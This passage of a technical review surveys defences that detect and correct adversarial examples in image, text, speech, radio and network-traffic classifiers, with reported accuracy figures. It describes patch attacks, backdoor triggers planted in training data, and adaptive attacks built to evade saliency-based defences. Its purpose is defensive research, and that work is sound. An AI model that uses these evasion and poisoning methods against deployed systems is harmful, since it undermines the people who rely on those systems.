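The push combines a direction towards each of the other labels, weighted by that label's current probability. Suppose the false label has probability 0.6, a third label 0.3 and the original 0.1. If the directions are equally long, the one towards the third label contributes three times as much to the push as the one towards the original.

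An untargeted attack that barely succeeds usually leaves the original label in second place, so the mixture points mostly toward that label. Zhao and colleagues estimated that for CW on CIFAR-10, the second-ranked label was 0.0005 away and the fifth-ranked 0.093, nearly 200 times as far. But for FGSM, which has a fixed budget, the distances were 0.30 and 0.34, so several wrong labels may be almost as easy to reach as the right one.

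Morimoto and colleagues illustrate each geometry with a CIFAR-10 adversarial example generated by FGSM targeting the fifth-ranked label. They plot the images with t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions and can distort distances and borders. The plots make both explanations plausible but don't show how often each one applies.

### Attacks that nobody has tried on these correctors

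Kao and colleagues report results only for untargeted or unspecified white-box attacks, not for JSMA, LocalSearch or HopSkipJump. The mask corrector might do well against LocalSearch, which produces isolated extreme pixels, because the mask search tends to select pixels that differ sharply from the blurred copy. Its performance against HopSkipJump is harder to predict, because that attack's ImageNet examples are so far from the original pictures.

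Neither corrector has been tested against CW with a raised confidence setting $\kappa$. When Zhao and colleagues raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 8 on CIFAR-10, the estimated distance to the boundary grew from almost nothing to 0.13, about a third of the distance for clean images, and the perturbation's $L_2$ size grew from 0.41 to 0.99. By the rough calculation used earlier, a harmless corrector would have to undo 25% of the attack at $\kappa = 8$, compared with less than 1% at $\kappa = 0$.

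That should hurt both methods, though this is uncertain because confident BIM examples were easier to undo than average ones in Kurakin and colleagues' photographs. Running both correctors on the same CW examples at several values of $\kappa$ would settle the question. It would also allow a direct comparison of the two methods, which the borrowed figures don't.

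## Patches and stickers: attacks confined to one region

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses a small region of the image, usually a square, and changes the pixels inside it without limit, so the change is easy to see. The best-known example is a printed sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster" whatever object it is placed beside. Some patches work only on the image they were made for, but universal patches are trained on many images and positions, so an attacker can print one and reuse it.

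Region editing is better suited to patches than to any other attack because a patch's altered pixels are all in one place. A defender who finds that place can remove the whole attack.

### Why a patch stands out

To change the predicted label, an attack has to overcome the original label's lead on the clean image. In a linear model, FGSM can spread that change over all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. A patch covering 2% of the image has only about 1,000 pixels, so each one has to contribute fifty times as much on average. Integrated gradients divides the score among the pixels, so the patch should stand out in the resulting map.

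Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, found the same concentration in gradient maps of real networks. High scores clustered densely around the patch, whereas the influential pixels in ordinary photographs were more scattered. But because of saturation, a patch can in principle support the false label and still score low in a gradient map, which may help an attacker hide it.

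Removing a patch also destroys little genuine evidence, because the patch has already destroyed whatever evidence it covers, even if the classifier needs it. Covering the entire patch undoes the whole attack, so $r = 1$ in the earlier condition $rS - c > S - m$, which reduces to $c < m$. The correction then works if the genuine evidence it destroys is less than the original label's margin, regardless of the attack's strength.

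### Blacking out the region

Hayes's defence treats the patch like a watermark to be removed. It computes a guided-backpropagation map for the current label, keeps the pixels above a threshold, closes small holes, and discards regions below a minimum area. It then blacks out the remaining regions in the image.

Hayes also tested an easier version in which the defender already knows where the patch is and fills it in from the surrounding pixels. These are the correction rates for image-specific patches on one ImageNet classifier:

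| Patch size | Location known, targeted | Found with the map, targeted | Found with the map, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the image | 99.2% | 98.0% | 63.0% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 40.3% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 67.2% | 30.1% |
| 25% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 13.6% |

The first column shows that even when a patch hides a quarter of the picture, the rest is enough to restore the label two times out of three. The map-based version restores only 15% of those labels, so most of its failures probably come from locating the patch badly, although blacking out a region may also do more harm than filling it in.

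Hayes's defence does worse against untargeted attacks because it relies on a strong gradient signal, and these attacks stop as soon as the label changes. Re-attack works better against untargeted attacks than targeted ones.

Even a clean image has a region that influences the classifier most, and that region is often the object itself. Hayes's defence caused the classifier to mislabel 12% of the clean images it would otherwise have labelled correctly, lowering accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%. In *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), Naseer and colleagues measured a larger drop of 22.8%. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, describes this as a general weakness of defences based on saliency maps.

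### Trying the region on other pictures

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, found a way to tell a patch from an important object. A universal patch should change the label of almost any picture, while a dog's face pasted into the corner of another photograph usually shouldn't. SentiNet works as follows:

1. It splits the image into segments, classifies each one, and notes the two most confident labels other than the current one.
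2. It computes Grad-CAM maps for the current label and the other two, and subtracts the regions they share. This helps to separate the patch from the real object.
3. It pastes the suspect region onto 100 clean images and counts how many take on the suspect label.
4. It repeats the test with noise in place of the region's contents, to check whether the region changes labels merely by covering things up.
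5. It compares both results with those for clean images and flags outliers.

SentiNet detected 98.5% of successful patches on ImageNet and correctly passed 95.3% of clean images. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, it detected the patch in 93.7% of frames. Chou and colleagues suggest that the mask used for detection could also remove the patch and recover the label, but they report only detection rates.

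SentiNet's original ImageNet tests used patches that covered about a quarter of the image. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021) ran SentiNet on patches covering 5% to 7%, and it caught only 73% of them. They attribute the misses to SentiNet's subtraction step, which deletes the patch from the mask if the patch also scores high in another label's map.

### Repainting the region

Jujutsu keeps the transplant test but simplifies the search. It averages plain-gradient maps over several noisy copies of the image, smooths the result so that a dense cluster scores higher than an isolated bright pixel, and draws a box around the highest point. The box covers about 20% of the picture. Jujutsu pastes the box's contents into the least important part of each of two clean images, and flags the original image if the model then gives both the same label as the original.

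Jujutsu repairs the image by masking the box and repainting it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce realistic images. The classifier then labels the repainted image. If the label hasn't changed, Jujutsu treats the alarm as false.

The table compares masking the whole box with masking and repainting it. Chen and colleagues define an adversarial example as one made from a correctly labelled image, so the figures are correction rates for the full pipeline, with missed detections counted as failures.

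| Dataset | Masked only | Repainted |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 75.1% | 81.4% |
| CelebA (faces of celebrities) | 48.1% | 64.6% |

Repainting helps most with faces. The GAN has no information about whose features were under the patch, so part of the gain may come from removing the blank box, since such boxes were absent from the classifier's training data. But when Jujutsu masked only a quarter of the pixels in the box, repainting lowered the ImageNet rate from 58.2% to 42.0%, because the GAN used the remaining patch pixels as context.

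Jujutsu raised false alarms on only 1.7% of clean ImageNet images, far fewer than Hayes's defence. But it depends on the patch being universal and targeted. Chen and colleagues also tried the repair on untargeted patches, skipping the transplant test, and had very limited success.

### Triggers planted in training

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) applies the same kind of repair to backdoor attacks. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with the training data, for example by adding a flower sticker to a tenth of the images and labeling them all "speed limit". The trained classifier then works normally on images without the sticker but labels images with it "speed limit". The sticker can look harmless because its effect comes from what the classifier has learned.

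Februus has no detector, so it processes every image. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label, replaces the area above a threshold with a plain box, and repaints the box with a GAN. For each dataset, Doan and colleagues chose the threshold that removed as much of the image as possible while lowering accuracy on clean test images by less than 2%.

Before the repair, every triggered image received the attacker's label. The results afterwards were:

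| Dataset | Clean images, before | Clean images, after | Triggered images, after | Attacks still succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 0.25% |
| German traffic signs | 96.8% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 0% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 97.0% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 0.12% |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 91.9% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0% |

The first three numeric columns give accuracy over all test images, not correction rates. Accuracy on triggered images nearly matches the original accuracy on clean ones, so Februus must have restored almost every label. On traffic signs, it did slightly better with triggered images than with clean ones, probably because the trigger draws the explanation map away from the sign, whereas on a clean image Februus repaints part of the sign.

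### Attackers who know about the map

Hayes's defence looks for dense clusters, so Hayes tested it against an attacker who still changed 2% of the image's pixels but could scatter them over a larger area. The correction rate fell from 98.0% for a compact patch to 29.9% when the pixels were spread over a quarter of the image, and to 4.6% when they could be anywhere. Hayes concluded that an attacker limited to a small region couldn't get past the defence.

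In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed that such an attacker can. They confined the patch to a square at the corner of the image and computed gradients as if the masking step did nothing, much as Athalye and Carlini had done with Pixel Deflection. Accuracy under Hayes's defence fell from 56% to 13% with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, and from 45% to 5% with one of 60 by 60. Naseer and colleagues' defence dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, without using an attribution map. Accuracy under it fell from 78% to 14% with the smaller patch.

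Later designers tested such attacks themselves and got better results. Chou and colleagues optimised patches to both fool the classifier and score low in Grad-CAM. The two aims conflicted, and at the best balance only about 10% of attempts achieved both. Subramanya and colleagues' hidden patches, described earlier, produced the chosen label 78% of the time. Chou and colleagues required each patch to work on 100 images, which may explain part of the gap. If so, SentiNet's resistance depends on the attacker wanting a reusable patch.

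When Chen and colleagues attacked Jujutsu's map, their patches' success rate fell from 99% to 4.9%. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the search was so slow that they had to cut it down. They averaged the map over 5 noisy copies instead of 50 and trained on 200 images, and one patch still took 18 days. They estimated that it would have taken 540 days with their original settings. In a separate test, the attacker trained patches to survive when Jujutsu masked only half of the box, and 28% to 60% of them succeeded, depending on the dataset. Masking the whole box lowered the average success rate from 48% to 22%.

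An attacker could also try to make the map highlight the wrong place. Chou and colleagues found that a patch in one corner couldn't move the Grad-CAM highlight to the opposite corner. Adding a second patch didn't help the attacker either, since SentiNet's masks covered both patches in 97.4% of cases. But both patches carried the attack, whereas a decoy would only have to score high in the map.

Jujutsu looks especially vulnerable to decoys because it draws its box around a single point. If that point were on a harmless decoy, the boxed region would pass the transplant test and Jujutsu would classify the image as clean. Chen and colleagues handle several patches by repeating the process until the suspect region passes the test, so a decoy could end the search in the first round.

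Februus defends against a stronger attacker, who controls the classifier's training. Doan and colleagues trained classifiers to keep the triggers out of the Grad-CAM map. A weak penalty on the map had little effect, and a strong one made both the classifier and the trigger less effective. After the repair, triggers split into several pieces succeeded only 0.32% of the time. A trigger covering a quarter of the image succeeded 1.93% of the time, but accuracy on the repaired images dropped to 80.6%. The most successful attack used a trigger that worked only on certain people's faces, and it still succeeded 15% of the time after the repair.

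### Finding patches by their appearance

A defender can also train a network to recognise patches directly. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) did this in *Segment and Complete* to protect object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a scene. Their segmenter estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch. They trained it first on patches made to fool the object detector, then on patches made to fool the segmenter itself.

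An attacker may still get the segmenter to miss part of a patch, so a second step fills in the shape. If the patch is a square of side $s$, this step covers every square of that size that differs from the segmenter's output in at most $\gamma s^2$ pixels. With $s = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the segmenter could get 2,000 pixels wrong and the final mask would still cover the entire patch. An attacker can try to push the segmenter's errors past that limit, where the guarantee no longer holds.

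On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, the defence left the detector's score on clean images unchanged at 49.0% mean average precision, a combined measure of finding and labelling objects. Under attack with 100-by-100-pixel patches, it raised the score from 14.4% to 45.0%. Liu and colleagues report that it also beat the alternatives when the attacker targeted the whole system. The segmenter is designed to detect patches rather than whatever the answer depends on, so it should be less likely than an attribution map to mark a real object.

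### A guarantee that doesn't depend on finding the patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers the image with masks at fixed positions instead of locating the patch. The masks are placed so that any patch up to a set size falls entirely under at least one of them. Along one dimension, masks of width $w$ placed $s$ pixels apart always hide a patch no wider than $w - s + 1$. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough for a 32-by-32 patch, which covers about 2% of the image.

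PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. It classifies the image 36 times, once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer, keeps it in place, and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 new answers match the minority answer, it returns that label.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

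The guarantee covers any image that the classifier labels correctly, before an attack, under every pair of masks. Suppose the image is a stop sign of this kind and an attacker adds a patch. One of the masks hides the patch completely, and the masked picture is then identical to the clean sign under the same mask, so the classifier answers "stop". This rules out a wrong answer at each step:

- In step 1, the 36 answers can't all be "speed limit", because at least one is "stop".
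- In step 2, suppose "speed limit" is a minority answer. One of the second masks hides the patch, which leaves a clean sign under two masks, and the classifier answers "stop". The answers disagree, so PatchCleanser rejects "speed limit".
- Step 3 could return "speed limit" only if it were the majority answer. But then "stop" would be a minority answer, and the mask that hides the patch would pass the test in step 2, because every second mask leaves a clean sign under two masks. PatchCleanser would return "stop" before reaching step 3.

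The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it covers every attack of that size, including those by attackers who know the defence. Xiang and colleagues can therefore measure robustness without running any attack. They take labelled test images, try all 666 combinations of two masks (including each mask paired with itself), and count the images that the classifier always gets right. On ImageNet, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of small blocks, had 84.8% accuracy on clean images without the defence.

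| Patch size | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy guaranteed under any patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

An attribution map can't support this argument because the defender computes it from the attacked image, so the patch's contents can affect where the mask goes. To prove that the mask always covers the patch, the defender would have to show that no possible patch can make the map highlight a different region. PatchCleanser avoids this problem because its masks are in the same places whatever the image contains.

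The guarantee holds only for patches up to a maximum size that the defender sets in advance. For a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, guaranteed accuracy is only 20.5%. Two patches are also harder to defend against than one patch of the same total area. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, guaranteed accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% for two covering 1% each. The guarantee applies to a share of test images, and a defender can't check whether it covers a particular new image without knowing its true label.

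*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) notes that PatchCleanser works with any image classifier because it changes only the input. Its main drawback is running time. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, and 79 milliseconds with a smaller set of masks that lowered guaranteed accuracy to 44.3%. Doan and colleagues measured 6 to 30 milliseconds for Februus, though on different hardware and mostly smaller images.

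Speed is one reason to keep using attribution, and Februus also works without being given the trigger's size. Wang, Xu and Li still used attribution in 2026, in their defence for robot arms.

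## What the method needs: a detector and a model that can be explained

Februus repairs every image it receives, but most correctors act only after a detector has flagged the image. Kao and colleagues assume that this detector is accurate, so their correction rates don't account for its mistakes. This assumption matters a lot because most images that reach a classifier in use are clean, so even a modest rate of false alarms can lead the corrector to spoil more correct labels than it restores.

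### When correction does more good than harm

Morimoto and colleagues measured this drawback by pairing re-attack with Zhao and colleagues' detector, Attack as Defense (A2D). A2D flags images whose labels change unusually easily under attack, and re-attack then relabels them.

With the version of A2D that uses BIM to probe images, the system correctly labelled 98.0% of adversarial examples on ImageNet, averaged over four attacks, but only 87.6% of clean images. A2D had let through the same share of clean images. Re-attack stops only when the label changes, so it evidently mislabelled every clean image that A2D wrongly flagged.

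Consider only images that the classifier would get right if nobody attacked them, and suppose that attackers successfully alter a share $p$ of these. Without a defence, accuracy is $1-p$. If the defended system labels a share $c$ of the clean images and a share $a$ of the attacked ones correctly, its accuracy is $c(1-p) + ap$. The defence therefore helps only if

$$p > \frac{1-c}{(1-c)+a}.$$

With $c = 0.876$ and $a = 0.980$, the defence breaks even when attackers alter 11.2% of images. Below that rate, the classifier does better without it. If attackers alter 10 images in 1,000, the undefended classifier makes 10 mistakes and the defended one makes about 123. In that case, roughly 93% of the images that A2D flags would be clean.

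The table gives the break-even point for each version of A2D, with FGSM as the re-attack. Boundary Attack is a decision-based attack that moves along the decision boundary towards the original image.

| Attack that A2D uses as its probe | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Break-even | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 87.6% | 98.0% | 11.2% | 86.6% | 88.7% | 13.1% |
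| BIM, $L_2$ version | 88.2% | 97.8% | 10.8% | 85.6% | 89.3% | 13.9% |
| JSMA | 86.5% | 97.7% | 12.1% | 85.7% | 89.9% | 13.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 88.6% | 95.5% | 10.7% | 96.4% | 74.1% | 4.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the version based on Boundary Attack performs worst of the four on attacked images because it misses many of them, but it raises far fewer false alarms. The JSMA version does better overall only when attackers alter more than 40% of the images, so most defenders would choose the wrong detector if they looked only at results on adversarial examples.

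The calculation counts all mistakes equally, which is often unrealistic. If mislabelling an attacked image is ten times as bad as mislabelling a clean one, the 11.2% falls to 1.2%. That might justify the defence in a system that attackers target often, but not in the driverless car, which would still misread one clean sign in eight.

Other defences lose fewer clean labels. By the same reasoning, X-Ensemble breaks even at about 7% against targeted CW on its 20 ImageNet classes. Pixel Deflection, which uses no detector, breaks even at about 1% against CW, although an attacker who knows about it can defeat it completely.

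Pairing re-attack with A2D may also help an attacker, who could move a correctly labelled image close to the decision boundary without crossing it. A2D would probably flag the image, and re-attack would then push it across. Morimoto and colleagues didn't test this.

### What happens to a wrongly flagged image

False alarms would matter much less if the corrector usually left correct labels alone. If it preserves a share $k$ of the correct labels on wrongly flagged images, the loss on clean images shrinks from $1-c$ to $(1-k)(1-c)$. For the BIM version on ImageNet, the break-even point falls from 11.2% to 6.0% if $k$ is 0.5 and to 1.2% if $k$ is 0.9, assuming the corrector does as well as re-attack on adversarial examples.

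Re-attack has a $k$ of zero by design. A defender could limit the push and keep the current label if the push doesn't change it, but this would add little to A2D. The detector already flags images according to how easily their labels change, so limiting the push is much like making the detector stricter.

A corrector that blurs a region is more likely to preserve a clean image's label, because it doesn't have to keep editing until the label changes. Kao and colleagues provide some evidence for this with clean images on which they found blurring less harmful than deletion. They plotted results for four of these images, always editing within the Grad-CAM region.

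This was a demanding test because the map of a clean image tends to mark the object itself. The result suggests that $k$ is above zero for blurring, but Kao and colleagues report no average rate. They also report no such test for the mask corrector. On a clean image, the corrector's search would work against the correct label, though stopping early could leave a confident correct label in place.

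Pixel Deflection preserved nearly all correct labels on clean images, but a detector's false alarms aren't a random sample of clean images. A2D flags the clean images whose labels are easiest to change, so a corrector is likely to change more of their correct labels. Measuring $k$ properly would require running the corrector on the clean images that its own detector flags.

### What each explanation method needs from the model

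Morimoto and colleagues also object that Kao and colleagues' method corrects inputs only for networks that explanation methods can handle. How serious this is depends on the explanation method. The table lists what each one needs to produce a map.

| Attribution method | What it needs | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients with respect to the input | One gradient |
| Integrated gradients | The same | 50 gradients in X-Ensemble |
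| Guided backpropagation | Gradients, and control over how they pass through ReLU units | One altered backward pass |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Weights, activations and a rule for each type of layer | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional grids, and gradients with respect to them | One gradient |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | The same | 20 to 50 gradients |
| iGOS mask | Gradients with respect to the input, and a blurred copy | About 200 to 400 gradients |
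| Occlusion | Output scores | One query per covered region |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE | Output scores | Often a thousand queries or more |

Grad-CAM has the narrowest range of these, since its usual form needs the grids of a convolutional network. Layer-wise relevance propagation also depends heavily on the network's design. Wang and colleagues couldn't apply their code for it directly to ResNet152, so they left that map out of the ImageNet version of X-Ensemble, though the problem may lie in their code rather than in the method. ResNet152 was the stand-in on which they made adversarial examples for the black-box tests, while the classifier they were protecting was VGG16, an older network with a simpler layout.

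The objection is much weaker for the mask corrector, because gradient-based re-attack also needs access to the model's internals. A defender who can compute the gradients for re-attack can also compute plain gradients, integrated gradients and an iGOS mask. Morimoto and colleagues note that re-attack could instead use a black-box attack, which needs no gradients, but they tested only white-box re-attacks. They reasonably point out that defenders can usually access the internals of their own models.

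A defender who can only submit inputs and read scores can still compute an explanation map. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records how far the label's score falls. LIME classifies many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the label's score when that mask is applied. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all possible subsets of the other features.

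These methods differ mainly in how many queries they need. Covering a 224-by-224 image with a 16-by-16 square takes 196 queries if the positions don't overlap, and 729 if the square moves 8 pixels at a time. Exact Shapley values for 20 regions involve 1,048,576 subsets, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of them. LIME and RISE commonly use between one thousand and several thousand altered copies of the image. At 4 milliseconds per query, roughly what CLIP needed in Su and Balogh's timings, 196 queries take 0.8 seconds and 4,000 take 16. Processing images in batches would shorten this, but it is still a lot of computation for one map, and the corrector may need several. Popovici's method already builds its map by covering patches, so correction with a query-based explanation is possible.

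Explanation methods can work on models that gradient-based re-attack can't, such as decision trees. A decision tree's output doesn't change when an input changes by a tiny amount, so there is no useful gradient to follow. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, uses the structure of the trees to compute explanations instead.

### When the region is a word

Attackers fool text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms or misspellings. *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) gives the example of a restaurant review that calls the fish and chips "excellent". Changing this word to "first-class" turned the classifier's answer from positive to negative. Because these attacks alter individual words, an experimenter can count exactly how many of the altered words a method finds.

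IT-DT protects classifiers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Both are transformers, networks that use attention weights to determine how much each word draws on the others. Sabir and colleagues considered LIME and SHAP too expensive for models of this size, so they combine the attention weights with their gradients. The method works as follows:

1. A detector made of decision trees flags suspicious texts. It uses statistics of the attention map and its gradients, along with how common the words are.
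2. The method lists the suspect words. A word is suspect if its attention score is in the top quarter, if masking it lowers the label's probability by more than 0.3, or if it is rare in the training data.
3. For each suspect, it collects up to 15 replacements from each of three sources: a synonym dictionary, BERT's own guesses for the missing word, and a list of words with similar meanings.
4. It scores every replacement by how much it changes the classifier's probability, how similar it is to the suspect and how common it is. It keeps the best one if the probability changes by more than 0.1 or the label changes.
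5. It stops when the label has changed and the detector accepts the new text. If this doesn't happen within three rounds, it asks for human review.

The masking test in the second step is a form of occlusion, and it needs far fewer queries for text than for images. At one query per word, it takes 16 queries for a typical film review in SST-2, 44 for a news item in AG News and 161 for a longer review in IMDB. Testing replacements takes more, since ten suspect words with 45 candidates each would need 450 queries per round.

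Sabir and colleagues tested IT-DT on these three datasets and on Yelp restaurant reviews. A median of 94.65% of the adversarial texts that the detector caught ended up with the right label. But the method was much less successful at finding the altered words. In the comparison of its parts, the combined search found about 76% of them, while the attention map alone found 66% and word rarity alone 58%. Only about 60% of the words the combined search listed had been altered.

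For two of the attacks, including BAE, which uses BERT to choose substitutes, the search typically missed more than half of the altered words. Yet IT-DT gave the right label to at least 85% of the texts it detected from each attack. So a corrector needs a map it can compute, but it can restore the label even when the map misses most of the changes, as re-attack can with images.

The number of labels explains part of this success. IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp each have only two, so removing the false label is enough. The median correction rate on these datasets was between 93.5% and 95.4%, compared with 82.5% on AG News, which has four labels. With two labels, a defender doesn't need a corrector for genuine adversarial examples, because switching each one the detector flagged to the other label would have corrected them all.

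Of the clean texts that IT-DT wrongly flagged, a median of 54.75% ended up with a wrong label. A high figure is bad because the formula counts wrong final labels, although Sabir and colleagues present it as evidence that the method avoids unnecessary changes. The likely cause of the wrong labels is the stopping rule, which accepts a repair only if the label has changed. The classifier may also have mislabelled some of these texts before the repair. IT-DT referred only about a quarter of the wrong cases for human review, so most of these errors would go unnoticed.

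This gives IT-DT a $k$ of at most about 45%, which is better than re-attack's zero. Its median accuracy over all clean texts, flagged or not, was 91.3%, against about 96% for the classifiers alone. For most attacks it labelled between 80% and 94% of adversarial texts correctly. The break-even point is therefore around 5%, though this is rough because it combines medians from different tests. The overall accuracy that Sabir and colleagues emphasise, a median of about 93%, is a more lenient measure because it counts a wrong label as a success if the system asked for human review.

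### Text correction without a map

*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) describes RS&V, the method that Morimoto and colleagues adapted to images by adding noise. RS&V makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each (80% for long film reviews) with random synonyms, leaving very common words unchanged. It then adds up the classifier's scores over the copies to get a new label. If the new label differs from the classifier's original one, RS&V flags the text and returns the new label.

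Wang, Xiong and He's preliminary experiment is a useful control for IT-DT. They attacked 1,000 news items and then replaced random words with a marker for an unknown word. Replacing 40% of the words restored the right label for about half of the adversarial texts, while accuracy on the clean texts stayed above 90%. Random synonyms did better, since they preserve more of the meaning. They take this as a sign that the altered words fool the model only in combination, so breaking up the combination is enough. They report that RS&V beat two earlier detectors, even when the attacker could also target the detection step.

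RS&V needs only output scores and a list of synonyms, with no training and no explanation. But it detects and corrects in a single step, so every false alarm on a correctly labelled text replaces the correct label with a wrong one.

RAPID, from Yang and Li's *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023), is closer to re-attack. A trained detector flags the text, and the corrector attacks it with further word changes meant to preserve its meaning. In one demonstration, changing "screw" to "bang" was enough to repair the text. RAPID chooses words partly by how much they matter to the classifier, so it also uses a kind of attribution, though it doesn't have to find the attacker's words. Yang and Li report defence accuracy more than 10% better than earlier methods.

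It is hard to say which of the three corrects text best, because their tests used different attacks, datasets and measures. The fairest test of IT-DT would keep its list of replacements but choose the suspect words at random. Sabir and colleagues compared ways of finding altered words but don't report how many labels each one restored.

### Speech and radio signals

Re-attack transfers to sound without any change in its settings. Morimoto and colleagues tested it on recordings of ten spoken commands, using 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each of five white-box attacks. These are the correction rates:

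| Re-attack | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 97.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The experiments left out black-box attacks after LocalSearch fooled the classifier only 0.3% of the time. The test is also easier than "speech recognition" suggests, because the classifier only has to choose among ten commands. A system that transcribes whole sentences has a vast number of possible answers, so the first new transcription re-attack reached could easily be another wrong one.

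The speech classifier is a convolutional network, so Grad-CAM should work on it too. A defender would still have to decide how to edit the region the map marks. Blurring a photograph removes detail the classifier often doesn't need, but smoothing a recording could erase the consonants that distinguish one command from another. Re-attack avoids this choice, which is an advantage when moving to a new kind of input.

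In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use an explanation to choose which parts of a signal to remove. Their classifier identifies how a radio signal carries its information, and an attack can make it mistake an FM signal for a digital one. After detecting an attack, they estimate the Shapley value of each position in the signal, using a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They remove the positions with negative values and fine-tune the classifier on adversarial examples processed in the same way. They report better accuracy than the methods they compared it with, especially under strong attacks.

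However, their derivation uses Shapley values for the true label, which a defender doesn't know for a new signal. Guessing the label wouldn't help, because removing everything that counts against a label tends to produce that label. In the attacked stop sign from earlier, blacking out the two pixels that count against "stop" gives "stop", and blacking out the one that counts against "speed limit" gives "speed limit". Their theory also assumes that nearly every position in a clean signal supports the right label, but two of the three pixels in the original stop sign count against "stop". The fine-tuning makes it even harder to tell how much the explanation contributes, as it did with X-Ensemble.

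### Network traffic

Explanations are also used in intrusion detection, where classifiers use a table of features to classify each connection as malicious or not. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses SHAP values to detect adversarial inputs to these classifiers. In one test, the detector wrongly flagged 0.45% of clean inputs, compared with 2.65% for a model trained on adversarial examples.

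This method only detects adversarial examples, but a corrector needs a low false alarm rate like this one. If re-attack followed the detector and the whole system labelled 98% of attacked inputs correctly, the break-even point would be about 0.5%. With a false alarm rate of 2.65%, the break-even point would be 2.6%.

Editing the features is harder than editing pixels. A record might list the number of packets, the total bytes and the average packet size, and changing only one of these would describe a connection that can't exist. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) deals with this problem for KernelSHAP by repairing each altered record before classifying it:

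$$z = \Pi\big(m\odot x + (1-m)\odot b\big).$$

Here $x$ is the record to explain, $b$ is a record of harmless traffic, $m$ marks which features to keep, and $\Pi$ adjusts the result so that the features are consistent with each other again. Apart from $\Pi$, this is the blend that Kao and colleagues' mask corrector uses, with harmless traffic in place of a blurred copy. Because $\Pi$ can change several features at once, the explanation's value for one feature may include the effects of others.

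A corrector could reuse the repair step, but replacing suspect features with values from harmless traffic would usually be a mistake. An attacker who disguises malicious traffic wants it labelled "harmless", and those values would make the classifier favour that label even more. If the classifier has only two labels, the defender can again swap them once a reliable detector has flagged the record. A corrector becomes useful when the classifier also has to name the type of intrusion, and it would then need substitute values that don't favour any label.
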